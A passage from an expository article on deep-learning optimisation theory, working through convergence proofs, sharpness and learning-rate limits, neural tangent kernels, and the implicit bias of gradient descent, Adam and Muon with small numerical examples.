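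A low exponent doesn't guarantee that learning is easy. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) notes that the exponent is at most 2 for most functions, but that periodic functions can have an exponent of 1 and still produce exponentially small gradients when the hidden direction has a large norm.

These theorems assume random bits, random patterns or normally distributed inputs, not photographs or text, and the lower bounds for parity are averages over a class of targets that are uncorrelated with one another. Abbe and Sandon expect image labels to be different. The objects in a photograph correlate with whether it shows an outdoor scene, which correlates with whether the top left pixel is sky blue, and a randomly initialized network is likely to correlate somewhat with that pixel already. SGD would then have a signal to follow from the first step. They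 offer this as an intuition, without proof.

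## For which settings is there a proof that training reaches a solution?

Several theorems guarantee that gradient descent reaches the fitting set, each under certain conditions on the settings, such as a small learning rate, a huge width or a suitable starting point. The two-weight network f(x) = a·b·x is small enough that we can work out by hand why the settings matter. We now write its loss as L = ½(ab − 1)², where the ½ only simplifies the formulas, and its error on the single training example as e = ab − 1.

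### Where the two-weight network ends up

The slope of the loss is e·b in the direction of a and e·a in the direction of b. With a tiny learning rate, gradient descent follows a smooth path called gradient flow, along which a changes at the rate −e·b and b at the rate −e·a. So a² and b² both change at the rate −2e·ab, and their difference c = a² − b² stays constant. The starting point therefore determines where the flow stops. If it starts at (2, 0), c is 4, and it stops where ab = 1 and a² − b² = 4, at about (2.06, 0.49).

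With steps of ordinary size, training can settle at a minimum only if the loss isn't too curved there. At a distance z from the minimum, in a direction with curvature λ, the loss is about ½λz² above its lowest value and its slope is λz. A gradient step with step size η replaces z with (1 − ηλ)z, which is closer to the minimum only if ηλ is below 2. For example, if ηλ = 2.5, each step overshoots and lands one and a half times as far away on the other side. The condition must hold in every direction, so a minimum is stable only if η times the largest curvature is below 2. This largest curvature, the top eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, is called the sharpness.

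On the curve ab = 1, the sharpness is a² + b², which equals √(c² + 4). At the endpoint of the flow from (2, 0) it is √20, or about 4.47, so training can settle there only if the learning rate η is below about 0.447. The flattest points are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with sharpness 2, so for η above 1 no point on the curve is stable, even though every point on it still fits.

A learning rate above 0.447 can still work from (2, 0), because training may end at a flatter point. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) uses the fact that each finite step multiplies c by 1 − η²e². Unless the steps are very large, this moves c towards zero and lowers the sharpness of the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (Kreisler, Nacson and colleagues, 2023) proves this decrease for scalar networks and also reports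 it in practical ones.

The exact limit on the learning rate comes from Liang and Montúfar (2025), in *Gradient Descent with Large Step Sizes*. Let s be the value of a² + b² at the start, and e the error there. For almost every start, training reaches the curve if η is below both 1 and 8/(s + √(s² − 16e)), and fails if η is above either. From (2, 0) the limit is 8/(4 + √32), or about 0.83. Applying the update rule from that start gives these results:

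| Learning rate | Final weights | Final sharpness | η × sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.47 | close to 0 |
| 0.1 | (2.04, 0.49) | 4.42 | 0.44 |
| 0.5 | (1.46, 0.68) | 2.61 | 1.31 |
| 0.8 | (−0.98, −1.02) | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.9 | none | none | none |

At 0.8, the second step overshoots so far that the run crosses to the other branch of the curve. At 0.9, three steps take the weights to about (11.7, 7.8) and raise the loss from 0.5 to about 4,100.

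Near the limit, the endpoint becomes unpredictable, and knowing the starting weights to more decimal places doesn't remove the uncertainty. Liang and Montúfar prove that in any region around a start on the boundary between success and failure, however small, different starts can lead to any final sharpness in the range of stable values, up to 2/η. Some starts in the region lead to (0, 0), which doesn't fit the data.

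These results are hard to extend even to matrices. Liang and Montúfar do so for special starting points, including the identity matrix. *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of training with large steps on general square target matrices. That analysis shows that the factors end up roughly balanced if training converges, but it doesn't prove that training converges.

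The loss function also matters. Gan considers losses l(ab) for which 3(l‴)² − l⁗·l″ is positive at the minimum, where primes denote derivatives. Binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification, meets this condition, but squared error does not, because the expression is zero. Suppose η is small and training starts near a minimum whose sharpness is slightly too high for η. Under Gan's condition, the weights oscillate, then drift along the curve, and settle where the sharpness is just below 2/η. The sharpness of large networks often hovers near the same threshold, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documents.

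### A condition that can replace convexity

Convexity makes gradient descent safe because a small gradient then means that the loss is near its minimum. In 1963 Polyak proposed a condition that asks for something similar directly. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires a positive number μ such that, at every θ,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ·(L(θ) − L*),

where L* is the lowest possible loss. Suppose also that moving the parameters by some distance changes the gradient by at most β times that distance. A step with learning rate 1/β then lowers the loss by at least ‖∇L‖²/(2β). By the PL inequality this is at least μ/β times the excess loss, so each step multiplies the excess by at most 1 − μ/β. With μ/β = 0.01, the excess shrinks about as fast as in the convex example with κ = 100.

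Optimisation researchers call this geometric shrinking a "linear rate". *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition* (Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt, 2016) shows that the PL inequality is weaker than the main conditions previously used to prove linear rates without strong convexity.

For the two-weight network, ‖∇L‖² = e²(a² + b²) = 2(a² + b²)·L, so the PL inequality holds along a path with μ equal to the smallest value of a² + b² on it. Gradient flow from (2, 0) keeps a² + b² at 4 or more, so the loss falls at least as fast as exp(−8t). The inequality fails at the origin, where the gradient is zero but the loss is ½. A proof for a network like this has to show that training stays in a region where the inequality holds.

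### Saddles and bad local minima

The point (0, 0) is a strict saddle, meaning that the gradient there is zero and the loss curves downwards in at least one direction. Here the loss curves downwards in the direction (1, 1) and upwards in the direction (1, −1). Gradient flow ends at this saddle only if it starts on the line a = −b, for instance at (1, −1). A line has no area, so a random start misses it with probability one.

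*Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016) proves more generally that the starting points that lead to strict saddles have zero volume if the learning rate is small enough. *First-order Methods Almost Always Avoid Saddle Points* (2017) extends this result to other methods that use only gradients. A later paper with almost the same title, *First-order methods almost always avoid saddle points* (2019), covers learning rates that shrink towards zero during training, provided they don't shrink faster than one over the number of steps.

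These theorems do not bound how long the escape takes. In the two-weight network, the escape from near the saddle is quick. With η = 0.1 and a start at a = b = 10⁻⁶, both weights grow by about 10 per cent per step and reach 0.1 after about 120 steps. Starting a million times closer to the saddle adds only about 145 steps.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*, construct other reasonably well-behaved functions on which gradient descent needs exponential time, even from fairly natural random starts. Zuo (2020), in *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2*, shows that two dimensions are enough for such an example, using runs that begin in an extremely thin band through the saddle. With occasional random perturbations, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in polynomial time.

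But a local minimum may lie outside the fitting set. *Local minima in training of neural networks* (Świrszcz, Czarnecki and Pascanu, 2016) gives an example with two ReLU units and seven parameters. The six training examples (x, y) are (−1, 5), (0, 0), (1, −1), (10, −3), (11, −4) and (12, −5), and some weights fit all of them exactly. At the bad minimum, one unit fits the last three examples exactly, while the other fits the best straight line to the first three, with errors of ⅔, 1⅓ and ⅔. To reduce these errors, that unit would have to switch off at x = 1, and no small change to its weights achieves that. Gradient descent with small steps can therefore stop at a total squared error of about 2.67, even though the network has more parameters than examples.

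### Why very wide networks reach zero training loss

For very wide networks, researchers can prove that training avoids such traps. The proofs follow the network's predictions instead of its parameters. Let u be the list of predictions on the n training inputs and y the list of correct outputs. Under gradient flow on the squared error,

du/dt = H·(y − u),

where H is an n × n matrix. Its entry for examples i and j is the inner product of the gradients of the network's outputs on xᵢ and xⱼ, so it measures how much a step that corrects one prediction also changes the other. This matrix is the neural tangent kernel evaluated on the training data. For the two-weight network with its one example, H is the single number a² + b².

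If the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above a positive number, every error shrinks geometrically, for the same reason as under the PL inequality. The difficulty is that H depends on the parameters and changes as they move. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that it hardly changes in a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer,

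f(x) = (1/√m)·Σ aᵣ·relu(wᵣ·x).

Here m is the number of hidden units, each aᵣ is randomly +1 or −1 and stays fixed, and gradient descent trains the weight vectors wᵣ, which start as draws from a bell curve. The inputs have length one. Let λ₀ be the smallest eigenvalue of the average of H over random starts. It is positive whenever no two inputs are parallel. The proof combines three facts:

- At the start, H is an average over m independent units, so for large m it is close to its expected value.
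- H depends only on which units are switched on for which inputs. If no weight vector moves further than a distance R, of order δλ₀/n², few units switch and the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
- While the eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2, the errors shrink so quickly that no weight vector moves further than √n·‖y − u(0)‖/(λ₀√m).

A large m keeps the argument from being circular. The weights stay close to their starting values only if the eigenvalue stays large, which itself requires the weights to stay close. When m is large, the factor 1/√m keeps the greatest possible movement below R, so the weights never move far enough for the eigenvalue to drop.

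With a finite learning rate η, the theorem requires a width of at least order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and an η of at most order λ₀/n². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random start, each step multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2, so training converges to the fitting set.

### How wide is wide enough?

With n = 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. The diagonal entries of the average of H are all ½, so λ₀ is at most ½. With λ₀ = ½ and δ = 0.1, the required width is about 1.6 × 10²² units, ignoring an unspecified constant. By comparison, the binarized network for handwritten digits had 4,096 units per hidden layer, and the largest models that Simon and colleagues describe have hundreds of billions of parameters. With the same values of n, λ₀ and δ, the learning rate would be at most about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and reducing the squared error by a factor of a million could take about 110 million steps.

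These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Du and colleagues chose simple probability bounds to keep the proof clean and expected others to reduce the required width. They also trained networks of various widths on 1,000 random inputs, each with 1,000 coordinates. Consistent with the theory, wider networks converged faster, fewer of their units switched on or off, and their weight vectors stayed closer to their starting values.

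*Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extends the argument to deep networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. For ordinary deep ReLU networks trained on n examples, the best earlier results needed a width of order n⁸ in every hidden layer, or 10²⁴ units for 1,000 examples. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) reduces this requirement to a single wide layer, the last hidden one. The proof tracks only whether the outputs of that layer remain linearly independent across the training examples, not the whole kernel. This independence ensures that some output weights can fit any labels.

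The required width of that layer depends on the starting weights. If the output weights start at zero and the other weights are large enough, n units suffice, or 1,000 in this example. With a standard random start, two-layer networks need order n² units, or a million, under some assumptions about the data. For deeper networks with smaller output weights than usual, Nguyen's headline figure is order n³ units, or a billion. The full formula also includes the cube of the input dimension or of the other layers' width, whichever is larger. For images with 784 pixels, this factor raises the requirement to about 5 × 10¹⁷ units.

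Classification can need far fewer units. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that the width of a two-layer ReLU network need only grow like a power of the logarithm of n, 1/ε and 1/δ. They also prove that gradient descent can reach an error rate of ε on new inputs with roughly 1/ε² examples and 1/ε steps, up to logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. For an error of 1 per cent, that is on the order of 10,000 examples and 100 steps. The analysis relies on how widely the kernel of an infinitely wide network separates the classes, which is information about the labels that the theorem of Du and colleagues does not need.

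### The price of staying close to the start

In the two-weight network, gradient flow from (10, 0) ends at about (10.0005, 0.1), and the kernel a² + b² rises only from 100 to 100.02. From (0.1, 0), the flow ends near (1, 1), and the kernel grows from 0.01 to 2. Both runs learn the same function, but only the first, in which the kernel stays nearly constant, behaves almost like a model that is linear in its parameters. Researchers call the first kind of training "lazy" and training in which the weights change substantially "rich".

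In a lazy network, the features, which are the hidden-unit outputs that the last layer combines into an answer, hardly change during training. The network learns by recombining the features it had at the start. With small steps and squared error, training gives the same result as kernel regression, a classical method that is linear in its parameters. This makes the proofs possible, but it also means they explain little about one of the main strengths of deep networks, which is learning new features. Simon and colleagues note that linearised networks don't capture this learning, so they often overestimate how many examples a real network needs. There is some evidence that fine-tuning a language model, meaning training it further on a narrower task, is close to lazy.

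Output scale, like width, helps determine whether training is lazy. In an experiment that Simon and colleagues reproduce, a network with 200 hidden units is trained to match a network with three. When the experimenters multiply the larger network's output by 30, its weights barely move. When they multiply the output by 0.1 instead, the weights grow and line up with the three units of the target network.

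The theorem of Du and colleagues also doesn't show that training reaches the good set. It only requires the labels to be bounded, so it guarantees zero training loss even for random labels like those in their experiment.

### Mean-field limits and deep linear networks

An infinitely wide network can change its features during training if we divide its output by the width, instead of by the square root of the width as in the lazy regime. Each unit then has to move much further to change the output. As the width goes to infinity, the network becomes a probability distribution over units, and training changes this distribution. Physicists call this kind of description, which follows a whole population instead of its individual members, "mean field".

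The early mean-field proofs rely on strong assumptions. As Du and colleagues summarise them, Chizat and Bach need an infinitely wide layer and continuous time, and their argument for ReLU units is only formal, not a complete proof. Mei and co-workers use a partial differential equation to follow SGD on the loss over the whole data source. In 2018 it was unclear whether this approach could explain why training reaches zero loss on a fixed training set.

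Deep linear networks, the smallest of which is a·b·x, also allow large changes in the weights, and they don't require infinite width. With two weight matrices and squared error, every point where the gradient is zero is either a global minimum or a strict saddle, so the bad local minima of the ReLU example can't occur. Exact formulas for the whole training run need more assumptions, which Simon and colleagues list as gradient flow, simplified data and carefully chosen starting weights. In the best-known case, the inputs are uncorrelated and the starting weights line up with the task, which splits the network into independent copies of the two-weight problem.

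In each copy, the network has to learn a product ab equal to some strength σ. If a and b start out equal, their product z grows at the rate 2z(σ − z), slowly at first and then suddenly. From z = 10⁻⁶, it takes about 0.8 units of time to reach half of σ = 10, but about 6.9 to reach half of σ = 1. So the network learns the stronger parts of the task first, and a run that stops at time 3 has learned the σ = 10 part almost perfectly and the σ = 1 part hardly at all. However, a network described by these formulas can compute only linear functions of its input.

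### Convergence proofs for transformers

Recent proofs cover simplified versions of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Its attention layers combine information from different positions in the input. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent on Learning Transformers with Residual Connections* (2025) proves that gradient descent converges to a global minimum at a linear rate if the starting weights meet certain conditions and the learning rate is small enough. Like the guarantee for wide ReLU networks, this one concerns the training loss.

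*Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher* (2026) proves stronger results for a one-layer transformer, assuming that a "teacher" model from a known class generates the labels. After T steps of gradient descent, the loss averaged over the whole source is of order 1/T, with matching upper and lower bounds, so making it ten times smaller takes about ten times as many steps. The paper also bounds the error on inputs from certain other sources.

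Convergence can also be proved when no parameters fit the data exactly. In *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026), each input to a one-layer transformer contains a small classification dataset, and the transformer learns to imitate a step of gradient descent on it. It can't do this perfectly, so the training loss never reaches zero. The paper still proves that this non-convex loss satisfies a PL inequality and that training converges at a linear rate to weights that carry out one step of normalised gradient descent, which rescales the gradient.

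Real language models have many layers, and their training text doesn't come from a teacher model of a known class. Engineers also often train them with AdamW, which adjusts the step size separately for each parameter. A convergence proof for plain gradient descent doesn't cover AdamW, even if the network and data meet the proof's other conditions.

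## When many parameters fit, which ones does training choose?

A proof that training reaches parameters that fit the training data does not establish which of those parameters it reaches. That depends on the training procedure's implicit bias, which we can calculate for simple models.

Suppose we train the linear predictor f(x) = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ on one example, the input (1, 2) with correct output 2. The fitting set is the line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2. Every point on this line gives the correct output for the training example, but each gives a different output, β₁, for the new input (1, 0).

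| Fit (β₁, β₂) | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | Output on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (10, −4) | 10.8 | 14 | 10 |

The first fit has the smallest Euclidean norm on the line, and the second has the smallest sum of absolute values. Which fit is good depends on the true rule, which the training example can't determine. If only the second input matters, the true parameters are (0, 1) and the correct output on (1, 0) is 0. If both inputs matter in proportion to their size in the training example, the true parameters are (0.4, 0.8). If the two inputs have large effects that nearly cancel, (10, −4) is right.

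### Gradient descent from zero

With the loss ½(β₁ + 2β₂ − 2)², the gradient is the current error times the input (1, 2). A run that starts at zero therefore stays on the line of multiples c·(1, 2). A point on this line fits only if 5c = 2, so the run can stop only at (0.4, 0.8). Each step with learning rate η multiplies the distance to this point by 1 − 5η. With η = 0.1, each step halves the distance, and any positive η below 0.4 gives the same endpoint.

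Every fit has the form (0.4, 0.8) + s·(2, −1). Because (0.4, 0.8) is perpendicular to (2, −1), the squared norm is 0.8 + 5s² by Pythagoras, which is smallest at s = 0. For (10, −4), s is 4.8 and the squared norm is 116.

The argument works for any number of examples and weights. Each gradient is a combination of the training inputs, so a run that starts at zero stays in their span, and the only fit in that span is the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. Gradients from small batches are also such combinations, so if the run converges to a fit, batch noise doesn't change the endpoint, and neither does momentum.

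The starting point affects which solution training reaches. A model that starts at (9.6, −4.8) also outputs zero on the training example at first, but it ends at (10, −4), because gradient descent never changes the part of β that is perpendicular to the data.

### The same predictor with squared weights

Suppose we now write each weight as βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ² and train the u's and v's, all starting at the same value α. The model can compute the same functions as before, and it starts at β = 0 whatever α is. Researchers call it a diagonal linear network because each input has its own path to the output.

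Let gᵢ be the slope of the loss with respect to βᵢ. Under gradient flow, uᵢ changes at the rate −2uᵢgᵢ and vᵢ at the rate +2vᵢgᵢ, so their product keeps its starting value α². It follows that βᵢ changes at the rate

−4(uᵢ² + vᵢ²)·gᵢ = −4√(βᵢ² + 4α⁴)·gᵢ.

Training the squared weights is therefore the same as training the plain weights with a separate learning rate for each. If α is large, these learning rates are nearly equal and training behaves like plain gradient descent. If α is tiny, each learning rate is nearly proportional to |βᵢ|, so weights that are already larger in magnitude grow faster.

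In the example, the second input is twice the first, so u₂ grows by the square of the factor by which u₁ grows. By the time u₂ has grown from α to about 1, a factor of 1/α, u₁ has grown by a factor of only 1/√α. This leaves β₁ at about α. As α goes to zero, the endpoint approaches (0, 1), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Solving the equations exactly gives these endpoints:

| Starting value α | β₁ (also the output on (1, 0)) | β₂ |
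|---|---|---|
| very large | 0.400 | 0.800 |
| 1 | 0.394 | 0.803 |
| 0.5 | 0.342 | 0.829 |
| 0.1 | 0.097 | 0.952 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.995 |

The general result comes from Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*. They prove that if gradient flow reaches a fit from this start, it reaches the one that minimises

Q(β) = α²·Σ q(βᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

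For small z, q(z) is close to z²/4, so a large α gives the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large z, q(z) grows like |z|·log|z|, and as α goes to zero the minimiser approaches the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. The theorem assumes, but doesn't prove, that the run reaches a fit.

Woodworth and colleagues show that gradient descent on the plain linear model finds the fitting parameters closest to where it started. On the squared model it generally does not, although its solution matches the closest one in both limits.

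### How small the start has to be

The endpoint can approach the sparse fit extremely slowly as α shrinks. Suppose the training input is (1, 1.1) instead of (1, 2), with correct output 1.1, so that (0, 1) still has the smallest sum. The two weights now grow at almost the same rate. With α = 0.01, training ends near (0.32, 0.71), and α must be about 10⁻¹¹ to bring β₁ down to 0.01. Woodworth and colleagues prove that an exponentially small α is always enough to get close to the smallest sum, and indicate that some problems require one. By contrast, a moderately large α is enough to get close to the smallest Euclidean norm.

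With extra depth, the start doesn't have to be as small. If βᵢ = uᵢ³ − vᵢ³, the limit for tiny starts is still the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, but in the same example α = 0.024 is enough to bring β₁ down to 0.01.

The difference between the two biases matters most when there are many inputs and few examples. Both lead to a perfect fit to the training data, but they need different numbers of examples to generalise well. If only r of d weights are nonzero, the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values needs roughly r·ln d examples, while the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number proportional to d. With five nonzero weights out of 1,000, that is on the order of 35 examples instead of 1,000, ignoring constants.

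An engineer can't make α as small as possible, because a run that starts closer to the saddle at zero takes longer to escape it. In experiments with deep nonlinear networks, Woodworth and colleagues found that standard starting weights lie right at the edge of the lazy regime, where the features hardly change.

The balance between the weights along a path also matters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) studies diagonal networks whose paths multiply two different weights, u and v, and shows that the initial value of u² + v² controls the transition between lazy and rich training. The initial weights (u, v) = (0.1, 0.1) and (1, 0.01) have the same product, but u² + v² is fifty times larger for the second pair, which pushes training towards the lazy regime. When the true rule was sparse, balanced initial weights gave the lowest test error.

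### Step size and batch noise

Woodworth's theorem assumes infinitely small steps. With a finite learning rate η, one step multiplies uᵢ by 1 − 2ηgᵢ and vᵢ by 1 + 2ηgᵢ, so it multiplies their product by 1 − 4η²gᵢ² instead of keeping it at α². If the products shrink equally for all the weights, the run continues roughly as if it had started from a smaller α, which favours sparse fits.

But the product usually shrinks by different amounts for different weights, and this can move the endpoint the other way. In the example with input (1, 2) and α = 0.1, gradient flow ends at (0.097, 0.952), while gradient descent with η = 0.1 ends at about (0.129, 0.935), further from the sparse fit. The first step multiplies u₁ by 1.4 and u₂ by 1.8. With infinitely small steps, u₂ would have grown by a factor of 1.4² = 1.96 by the time u₁ had grown by 1.4, so larger steps make u₂ grow less relative to u₁.

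Batch noise adds to the shrinking because the factor contains the square of the slope. Suppose a weight has slope +1 on one example and −1 on another. The full-batch slope is zero, so full gradient descent does not change the product. SGD with one example per step and η = 0.1 multiplies the product by 0.96 at each step, and if the slopes stayed the same for 50 steps, it would fall to 13 per cent of its starting value. Noise spread evenly over the weights therefore favours sparse fits. The noise stops once the model fits every example, because the slope on each example is then zero.

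In the plain linear model, however, step size and batch noise don't change which solution training reaches. So whether they affect the solution depends on how the model is parameterised, even when the functions it can compute are the same.

### Classification and the maximum margin

For classification, engineers usually train with the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−y·w·x)), where w is the list of weights, w·x is the model's output and the label y is +1 or −1. This loss is never zero. If some w classifies every training example correctly, multiplying w by a number greater than 1 always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit as training continues. This scaling doesn't change the classifications, which depend only on the direction of w.

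Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where this direction goes. For a linear model, data that some w separates perfectly, and any learning rate below a known limit, the weights after t steps are

w(t) = ŵ·log t + ρ(t).

Here ŵ is the shortest vector with y·ŵ·x ≥ 1 for every training example, and ρ(t) is a remainder that stays bounded for almost every dataset. The direction of ŵ is the maximum-margin separator, which leaves the largest possible gap between the boundary and the nearest training examples. The starting point doesn't affect the limit.

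The proof uses the exponential tail of the loss. Once an example is far on the correct side of the boundary, it contributes to the gradient in proportion to e^(−y·w·x), so the examples closest to the boundary soon outweigh all the others. The weights become a combination of these closest examples, which characterises the maximum-margin separator.

The direction of the weights approaches its limit at a rate of 1/log t, while the loss falls like 1/t. An example is the single input (1, 2), now labelled +1, with the loss e^(−w·x), which has the same tail as the logistic loss. Under gradient flow from w = (2, −1), the weights are (2, −1) + c·(1, 2), where 5c = ln(1 + 5t), and the loss is e^(−5c). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 2), and w is still 20 degrees away from it when the loss has fallen to 10⁻⁶. At a loss of 10⁻¹² it is 10 degrees away, and getting within one degree takes a loss of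 about 10⁻¹²⁴.

A run that stops can therefore return a different classifier from the one in the theorem. On the new input (1, −1), the output is 3 − c, which is positive if training stops at a loss of 10⁻⁶ but negative, as it is for the maximum-margin separator, if training stops at 10⁻⁷. Both runs classify the training example correctly, and most engineers would consider both finished.

The slow rate also affects when to stop training. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the CIFAR10 photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), its error on held-out images fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent, while its loss on the same images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. As the weights grow, the model's predictions become more confident, including the wrong ones, which dominate the loss. Someone who stopped when the held-out loss was lowest would have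 kept a clearly worse classifier. The theorem doesn't cover this network, but it explains the same pattern in the linear case.

*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) proves that dividing each step by the size of the gradient speeds up the margin's convergence from a rate of 1/log t to log t/√t, where t is the number of steps. After a million steps, 1/log t is about 0.07 and log t/√t is about 0.014. After a trillion, they are about 0.04 and 0.00003.

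### When the limit is out of reach

If a diagonal network is trained on classification forever, its starting scale doesn't determine whether it ends in the rich regime. But for any target loss, a large enough starting scale keeps the network in the lazy regime until it reaches that loss. Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) found in *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* that a diagonal network of depth D with starting scale α leaves the lazy regime when log(1/loss) becomes comparable to α^D.

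In one simulation by Moroshko and colleagues, with three training examples, depth 2 and α = 1, getting close to the limit required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, far below the smallest positive number in the standard 64-bit format, about 10⁻³²⁴. With α = 100, just leaving the lazy regime required a loss of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁰⁰. At ordinary starting scales and losses, the classifier matched neither limit, and they conclude that the bias in realistic settings still needs to be worked out. A smaller starting scale or a deeper network helps, but if the scale is too small, training gets stuck near the saddle at zero.

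So a theorem about the limit of training can be correct and still describe a classifier that no real run produces. To use such a theorem in a guarantee, an engineer would also need a bound on how far the classifier is from that limit when training stops.

### A case that no norm explains

In all these examples, training minimises a norm of the weights or a similar measure of size. Many researchers hoped the same would hold for deep networks, with a suitable norm for each architecture. In matrix factorisation, the natural candidate was the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. These values measure how strongly the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions.

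*Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms* (Razin and Cohen, 2020) gives a counterexample in which the task is to complete a 2 × 2 matrix. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, and the bottom-right entry is 0. The top-left entry, z, is unknown, and any value fits. Every common matrix norm is smallest at z = 0, and bounding any matrix norm also bounds z.

By contrast, the matrix gets closer to rank one as z grows, although its rank is always 2 because its determinant is −1 for every z. At z = 0 both singular values are 1. At z = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.1, so one direction accounts for nearly all of the matrix's effect.

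Razin and Cohen write the matrix as a product of two or more matrices and train these by gradient flow from small, balanced random starts. With probability at least one half, every norm of the matrix grows towards infinity as the loss goes to zero. This happens because gradient flow from such a start never changes the sign of the determinant, and half of the random starts have a positive determinant, while every fitting matrix has a negative one. For the determinant to stay positive, the product of the diagonal entries must stay above the product of the off-diagonal entries, which approaches 1 as the loss falls. The bottom-right entry goes to zero, so the other diagonal entry, z, has to grow without limit.

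Here z is the prediction on unseen data. If the true value is 0, the prediction gets worse as training continues, even though the training loss keeps falling. If the bottom-right entry were 0.01 instead, z = 100 would give the matrix rank one, so a large prediction would be right if the true matrix had low rank.

Razin and Cohen propose thinking of gradient descent as lowering rank rather than a norm. Their experiments with tensor factorisation, which corresponds to a certain kind of nonlinear network, also found low-rank solutions. These results are still far from a general theory. Moroshko and colleagues restate a theorem of Lyu and Li for ReLU networks and other models in which multiplying all the parameters by a positive constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. In these models, if the classification loss goes to zero, any limit of the parameters' direction satisfies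 the first-order conditions for having the smallest norm among parameters with margin at least 1.

That theorem covers deep nonlinear networks, but its conclusion is weak because a point can satisfy first-order conditions without being the best, as saddle points do. It also concerns the size of the parameters, and Soudry and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to translate this in general into a statement about the function the network computes. Regression with deep nonlinear networks has no general formula like Q either.

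### How different optimisers choose

An optimiser can change the implicit bias without any change to the model. One way to see this is to ask which step of a given size lowers the loss fastest, to a first approximation. The answer depends on how we measure the size of a step:

- If we use the Euclidean norm, the best step points along the negative gradient, as in gradient descent.
- If we use the largest change to any single weight, the best step changes every weight by the same amount and takes only the signs from the gradient.
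- If we use the largest singular value of the change to a weight matrix, the best step has equal singular values in all the directions that the gradient contains.

Adam, the optimiser on which AdamW is based, is close to the second kind. It divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient, which removes most of the information about the gradient's size. In the example with β₁ + 2β₂ = 2, the slope for β₂ is always twice the slope for β₁. The division cancels this factor, so Adam moves both weights equally, apart from the effect of a tiny constant added for numerical safety. If it starts from zero and converges, it ends at (0.67, 0.67), where the larger of the two weights is as small as possible. On the new input (1, 0), it outputs 0.67, while gradient descent outputs 0.4.

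Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, is a spectral method of the third kind. It averages the gradient over time and then makes the singular values of the result approximately equal. Suppose the gradient is the 2 × 2 matrix with 3 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere. Its singular values are 4, for the direction (1, 1), and 2, for the direction (1, −1). Gradient descent moves twice as far in the first direction as in the second. Taking only the signs of the entries gives a matrix of ones, which doesn't move in the second direction. The spectral step is the identity matrix, which moves equally far in both. For our linear predictor, whose weights form a single row, the spectral step is a rescaled gradient step, so Muon would end at (0.4, 0.8), as gradient descent does.

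In classification, Soudry and colleagues compared gradient descent and Adam on a small dataset with one input stretched by a factor of 20. Both separated the training data, but after two million epochs Adam had not converged to the maximum-margin separator. They also cite later work by Gunasekar and co-workers showing that with AdaGrad, another method that adapts each weight's step, the limiting direction can depend on the starting point and the learning rate. So even in this simple case, AdaGrad has no single answer like the one for gradient descent.

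*The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of Adam's division by replacing the square root with a power p, so that p = 0 gives SGD with momentum and p = ½ gives Adam. In our example, p = ¼ ends at (0.52, 0.74), between the endpoints of the two methods, and the learning rate doesn't change this endpoint as long as the run converges. Similarly, in the paper's controlled experiments, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared when runs were compared at the same training loss, but p still changed how the updates were distributed over the weights. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a larger p lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

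This contrast does not always hold. In the two-weight network, the learning rate changed the final weights even among runs that reached zero loss.

### Do optimisers produce qualitatively different solutions?

Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that researchers focus too much on how fast an optimiser converges and too little on the kind of solution it finds. In their view, the architecture determines which functions a network can represent, but the optimiser helps determine which of those functions training can reach. They recommend designing optimisers to find solutions with particular properties, such as sparse weights or resistance to forgetting.

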